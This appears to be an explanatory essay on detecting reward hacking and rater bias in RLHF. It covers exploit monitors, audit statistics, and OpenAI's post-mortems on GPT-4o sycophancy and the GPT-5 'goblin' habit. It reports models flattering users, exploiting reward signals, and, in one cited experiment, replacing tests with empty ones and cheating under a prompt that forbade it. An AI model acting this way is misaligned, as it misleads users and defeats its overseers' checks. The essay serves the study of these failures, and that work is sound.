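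The better version of the agent detected all six exploits. Its estimates of when they began were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the slow format exploit. General coding agents with similar access also detected all six, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from 16 steps separately, missed three exploits. Giving it the rewards did not help. Its failure fits the distinction between per-response and population-level alarms, since a single response that ends with "feel free to ask" is unremarkable.

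The agent identified the timing better than the cause. For example, it described the tone exploit on HealthBench as padding with commentary. All six test runs contained an exploit, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from them.

Because the agent receives no better labels, it has to rely on its own assumptions about what deserves a reward. A language model can reasonably flag medical answers as suspicious if they start to contain self-praise that no rubric calls for. It would have less reason to flag the travel assistant for starting to give more direct recommendations.

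### Relabelling a sample

Most developers have neither an answer key nor a judge with a planted bias, but they can ask better raters to relabel a sample. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the website behind the general reward in the QuALITY experiment, reports such an audit. Experts used search engines to check the facts in 160 randomly chosen comparisons. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The paper attributes the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

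Two other audits found smaller gaps or none. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers spent up to ten minutes on each of 470 coding comparisons. They agreed with the original votes in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases, and with each other in 83.2%. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time, excluding ties.

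These figures are reassuring about careless voting, but an agreement rate mixes random label noise with systematic error. Suppose experts relabel 470 of the travel assistant's comparisons and disagree with the raters on 94, for an agreement rate of 80%. Suppose too that each of the 94 sets a direct recommendation against a list of options, and that the experts favour the two kinds equally often overall. If the raters chose the recommendation in 47 of the 94, there is no sign of bias. If they chose it in 60, that is 2.7 standard deviations above half, which is good evidence that they favour recommendations more than the experts do. The agreement rate is 80% in both cases, so an audit should report the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

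The audit sample should include responses from the current policy. In the QuALITY experiment, people approved a much larger share of the wrong answers after training than before, so an audit of the starting model's responses would have understated the problem.

### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can test for a particular bias by constructing pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. This is more efficient than relabelling ordinary comparisons, where the responses differ in many ways at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* constructed such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The audit compared the two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both.

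For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice served as the standard. The tested models disagreed with that choice in 39.4% of cases on average. For the reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% on structure, because people liked lists too. Further training on pairs in which the version with the added feature was labeled worse reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%.

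The method depends on changing only the intended feature. For example, jargon often makes a response longer, so a test for jargon can end up measuring length instead. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reduces this problem in its tests of other biases by excluding source pairs whose rejected response is more than twice as long as the preferred one.

Scoring such pairs with a reward model costs very little, but finding out what careful people prefer is expensive. An auditor who is sure that a feature should make no difference can rely on that assumption instead of collecting new labels.

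### The cost of finding a small preference

Suppose an auditor has pairs in which the direct recommendation and the list of options are equally good, so raters should choose each half the time. They actually choose the recommendation 55% of the time. To detect this with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 comparisons.

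The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 comes from the chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss, and the 0.05 is the difference to detect. With 784 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the auditor raises the alarm when the observed share is more than 3.5 points from 50%. If the true share is 55%, the auditor raises the alarm about four times in five.

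At ten minutes each, 784 judgements take about 131 hours. The whole human study by Wen and colleagues took 150. The cost also grows with the square of the precision required:

| True share choosing the recommendation | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 53% | about 2,180 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Small preferences like these occur in real data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined a sample of 2,500 training comparisons. When only one response contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. The responses also differed in other ways, so this does not establish that people prefer jargon itself. An audit of 100 comparisons can reliably detect only preferences of about 64% or more.

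Constructed pairs save a lot of work. In the travel assistant's labelled data, only 18% of pairs compare a direct recommendation with a list of options. An auditor using ordinary pairs would have to collect more than 4,300 to find 784 useful ones, and the two responses in each would still differ in other ways.

Testing many features requires even more comparisons for each one. If 20 features make no difference, testing each at a 5% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to about 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of comparisons needed per feature from 784 to about 1,490.

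Training amplifies a small preference, so a population-level alarm can detect the preference's effect on the policy from a few dozen responses. This makes the alarm useful for choosing which feature to audit.

### Auditors with the same bias

A comparison with experts measures only the difference between their preferences and the raters'. If both groups choose the direct recommendation 55% of the time when 50% would be right, no number of comparisons will reveal the error. If the experts choose it 53% of the time instead, the gap is only 2 points, and detecting it takes 4,900 comparisons even when the experts' rate is known exactly.

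Extra time helps with mistakes that come from haste, such as accepting a false claim that the rater could have looked up, but it may not change a preference for longer or more confident answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing language models, observes that many biases in preference data reflect general tendencies in human judgement rather than annotator errors, so they are hard to remove during data collection. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs themselves may be misled in the same way as everyone else.

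In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. The paper treats matching the human rate as ideal. But if the target preference is for neutral answers, both rates should have been well below half.

A different language model may not provide an independent check either. In the CHERRL experiments, the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. On IFBench, which checks whether responses follow specific instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for some of the same features that the planted bias rewarded.

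### Features that no one thought to test

A single-feature comparison also requires someone to name the feature. Auditors now know to test for length and flattery, but few would have tested for the creature words that OpenAI later audited, which the next section describes.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for candidates automatically. It generates possible explanations for each reward model's choices on 50 preference pairs. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model chose differently from people on that pair and the score responds as expected when the feature is edited in both directions. This can find features that no one suspected, but it will usually miss a bias that the reward model shares with people, because both will make the same choice. The sample is also small, so a feature that appears in one pair in 100 will be absent from all 50 pairs about 60% of the time.

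*UNMASK* (2026) looks for simple features that predict which responses people preferred. In RewardBench 2, it found the familiar patterns of length and formatting without being told to look for them. But in the subset on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. The labels there may have no superficial pattern, or they may have one that the method's vocabulary of features cannot express.

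## Two OpenAI post-mortems: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in the GPT-5 series

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people. A year later the company explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. Nobody had introduced these faults deliberately, and OpenAI had no set of correct answers that would have exposed them. In both cases OpenAI found a reward that was probably involved, but it has not published enough to establish exactly what was wrong with the reward.

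### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore an earlier version.

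OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

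Changing the weights can do this even if the signals stay the same. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.3 points below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 points above it on the thumbs signal. With weights of 90% and 10%, the agreeable answer's combined score is 0.22 points lower than the frank one's. With equal weights, it is 0.10 points higher. If the KL penalty weight λ is 0.1, this change in weights raises the odds of an agreeable answer from about a ninth of the starting model's odds to about 2.7 times them.

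Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but changes that are too small to make the reward favor agreement individually can do so together. For example, if agreeing with the user lowers the reward by 0.22 points and each of three changes adds back 0.08, any one change still leaves a penalty of 0.14, while all three together produce a bonus of 0.02.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

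OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover subjects like mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers had built many candidate versions, and that users in the A/B tests preferred the responses of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

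OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because a developer can measure a fault once someone has named it, but can do much less with a vague sense that something is off.

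OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Were the thumbs wrong?

If the Model Spec is the target preference, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that reward flattery are labels with a systematic error. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A rating records how the user felt about an answer at the time, and someone who enjoyed hearing that they should quit their job may feel differently a month later.

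The A/B test is the best evidence for this reading. Ordinary users compared the new model's own answers with the old model's and preferred the new ones. If covariate shift had been the problem, these fresh judgements should have gone against the new model. However, the test did not isolate the effect of flattery. OpenAI had also been trying to improve the model's science and coding, so users may have preferred it in spite of the flattery.

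Some evidence points to covariate shift instead. OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as everyone had HH. If typical users disliked it too, the reward model may have extrapolated from mild praise they enjoyed in earlier answers to stronger praise they would have rejected. But vocal users may not be typical, and OpenAI has not published how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changed after the release.

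A third reading is that the thumbs ratings were sound and OpenAI gave them too much weight. They recorded what users liked, which was one of the things OpenAI wanted to know. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is hard to choose between blaming the labels and blaming the weights, because the ratings would have done no harm if they had been given no weight, and the primary signal would not have been needed to hold them in check if they had been unbiased.

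The prompts had also changed. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous in such conversations, and OpenAI may have trained the primary signal on few of them, but it does not describe the signal's training data.

The new signal first appeared in April, so it cannot explain all of the flattery, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. User feedback may still have had some influence before April, since OpenAI describes thumbs data as a normal part of how it shapes its models.

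As one remedy, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Users were already more likely to return daily with HH, and in a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of satisfaction.

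### What alarms might have shown about the flattery

OpenAI does not report running a novelty alarm on the update, so what follows is inference. A per-response alarm would probably have missed most of the flattery, because friendly praise is common in chatbot answers. A population-level alarm that counted praise, or agreement with the user, would very probably have fired, given how quickly people noticed the change. But OpenAI had deliberately adjusted the default personality, so its staff would have expected the tone to change and could easily have attributed the alarm to that adjustment.

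The choice of reference distribution would also have mattered. If OpenAI had compared HH with the March version, some of the flattery would have counted as normal. After the rollback to that version, the alarm would have stopped even though the restored model was still sycophantic.

An easier check would have been to plot the reward signals separately, though OpenAI does not say whether it did so. If the total reward rose during training while the primary signal fell, that would have suggested a conflict between the reward signals, which a single combined score hides. This check is a kind of disagreement alarm, although the signals it compares measure different things.

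### 175% more goblins

User complaints also led OpenAI to discover the goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users found the model oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

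The goblin problem got worse with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user named pants2 counted three goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI then broke down its count by the ChatGPT personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

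This suggested a fault in the training for that personality. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing outputs from the same task was important because fantasy stories are likely to include goblins and might also score higher for unrelated reasons. A comparison across tasks could not separate the effect of the goblins from those other reasons. Even within one task, though, an answer that blames a gremlin for a software bug is probably more playful throughout, so it may have scored higher for its playfulness rather than for the creature. Pairs of answers that differed only in the creature would have helped to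 settle this, but OpenAI does not mention any.

The 76.2% is also a share of datasets and does not give the size of the advantage, which could have been small. With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 points is enough to multiply a rare word's frequency by 2.7, about the size of the rise after GPT-5.1.

### What was wrong with the Nerdy reward

OpenAI does not say that human labels caused the preference for creatures. It also does not say whether the reward came from a model trained on comparisons or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Raters may have scored whimsical metaphors too highly. Or a reward model may have been trained on a few good nerdy answers that happened to contain goblins, and generalized too far. Or a judge model may have had the preference itself. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy can pick up a judge's trait from the judge's scores alone, though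 in one setting the effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the judge's persona.

It is also possible that every individual score was reasonable. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. A rater who sees one goblin cannot know that a regular user has already seen forty. Suppose people enjoy an occasional goblin but are tired of them by the time they appear in one answer in five. A small bonus for each goblin would then be correct only until the policy learned to use them often. New labels would not help if raters still saw one answer at a time. The fault would be in the design of the reward, which scores each response separately even though people's preference depends on how often goblins appear. This explanation fits the complaints well, but OpenAI has not published the evidence that would confirm it.

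### From the Nerdy prompt to all the others

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same factor with and without the prompt. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses with a goblin doubled from 8% to 16%, the share of other responses might have gone from 0.1% to 0.2%. The second increase is much smaller in percentage points, but it applies to 39 times as many responses.

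The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty has no such effect, because it adjusts the policy separately for each prompt. Goblins stay as frequent as before on prompts where they earn no reward. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns on one can appear on another. The Nerdy reward never scored those answers, so label error and covariate shift, as defined for a reward model, do not describe this part of the failure. A monitor that checked only the answers the reward scored would also have missed them.

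OpenAI concludes from the parallel rise that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but another change that encouraged goblins everywhere could have produced the same curves. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI does not report one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the question in small open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to imitate examples of the goblin habit, without any reward, and then counted how many answers mentioned a goblin. The table shows averages over three specific system prompts, such as a persona.

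| Training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Goblin mentions stayed confined to the system prompt used in training unless the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. In that case, further training under the specific prompt also raised mentions under the other prompts, from 46.4% to 68.0%. When the researchers trained with only the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt as the system prompt, goblin mentions likewise stayed mostly confined to that prompt. These results would fit OpenAI's account if its models already had a slight tendency to mention goblins in ordinary use.

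Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than imitation does. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for writing code that passed a test, but the model could replace the test with an empty one. After training under a single programming prompt, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. When they added a penalty for changing how the model answered without a system prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. The two experiments involve different habits and prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

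### Goblins in the training data

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI takes some of these examples from its models' outputs. Once the Nerdy reward had made goblins more common in those outputs, more of them could enter the fine-tuning data and teach the habit again without any reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

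OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 launched without it. GPT-5.5 still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, whether or not GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are counted, so retiring the personality was not enough. It is unclear how much the reused examples contributed. OpenAI does not say how many there were, and the faulty reward may also have been active for part of GPT-5.5's training, which began before OpenAI found the cause.

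Reuse would also have weakened any novelty alarm that took the new fine-tuning data as its reference distribution.

### Someone has to suspect the word

OpenAI does not describe a general novelty alarm in this case either. It gives only relative increases, so estimating what such an alarm would have found requires assuming a starting rate. Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2.75 in 1,000. Even a per-response alarm that flagged every one of those answers and only 1% of the rest would have flagged between three and four other answers for each one with a goblin. Reviewers might also have found the goblins charming and not treated them as errors.

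A population-level count would easily have detected the rise. In 100,000 answers, the same rise takes mentions of "goblin" from 100 to 275, which is far too large an increase to be chance. It is harder to decide that "goblin" deserves attention, because a new model probably uses thousands of words more or less often than the old one did, mostly for harmless reasons. OpenAI had this count in November because one researcher had noticed the word, and even then it did nothing more about it for months.

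OpenAI already knew about one of the words, but it learned that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit only when it later searched the training data. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Small spot checks can miss such a habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of asking GPT models short questions, ten times each, such as their favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.5 hardly ever answered "goblin", and the piece treats this as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But a habit that appears in one answer in 50 will not appear in any of ten answers 82% of the time, and one-word answers leave no room for the metaphors in which the goblins usually appeared.

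Starting from the reward avoids having to choose a word. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes training a language model to write readable grading criteria that reproduce a reward model's preferences as closely as possible. If such criteria had mentioned whimsical creatures, someone might have questioned that preference before training on the reward began. But the method can't determine whether a preference is a mistake, and the criteria might have left out a slight one.

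OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Like the word counts, the instruction addresses a habit that people had already noticed, and would not address a new one unrelated to creatures.
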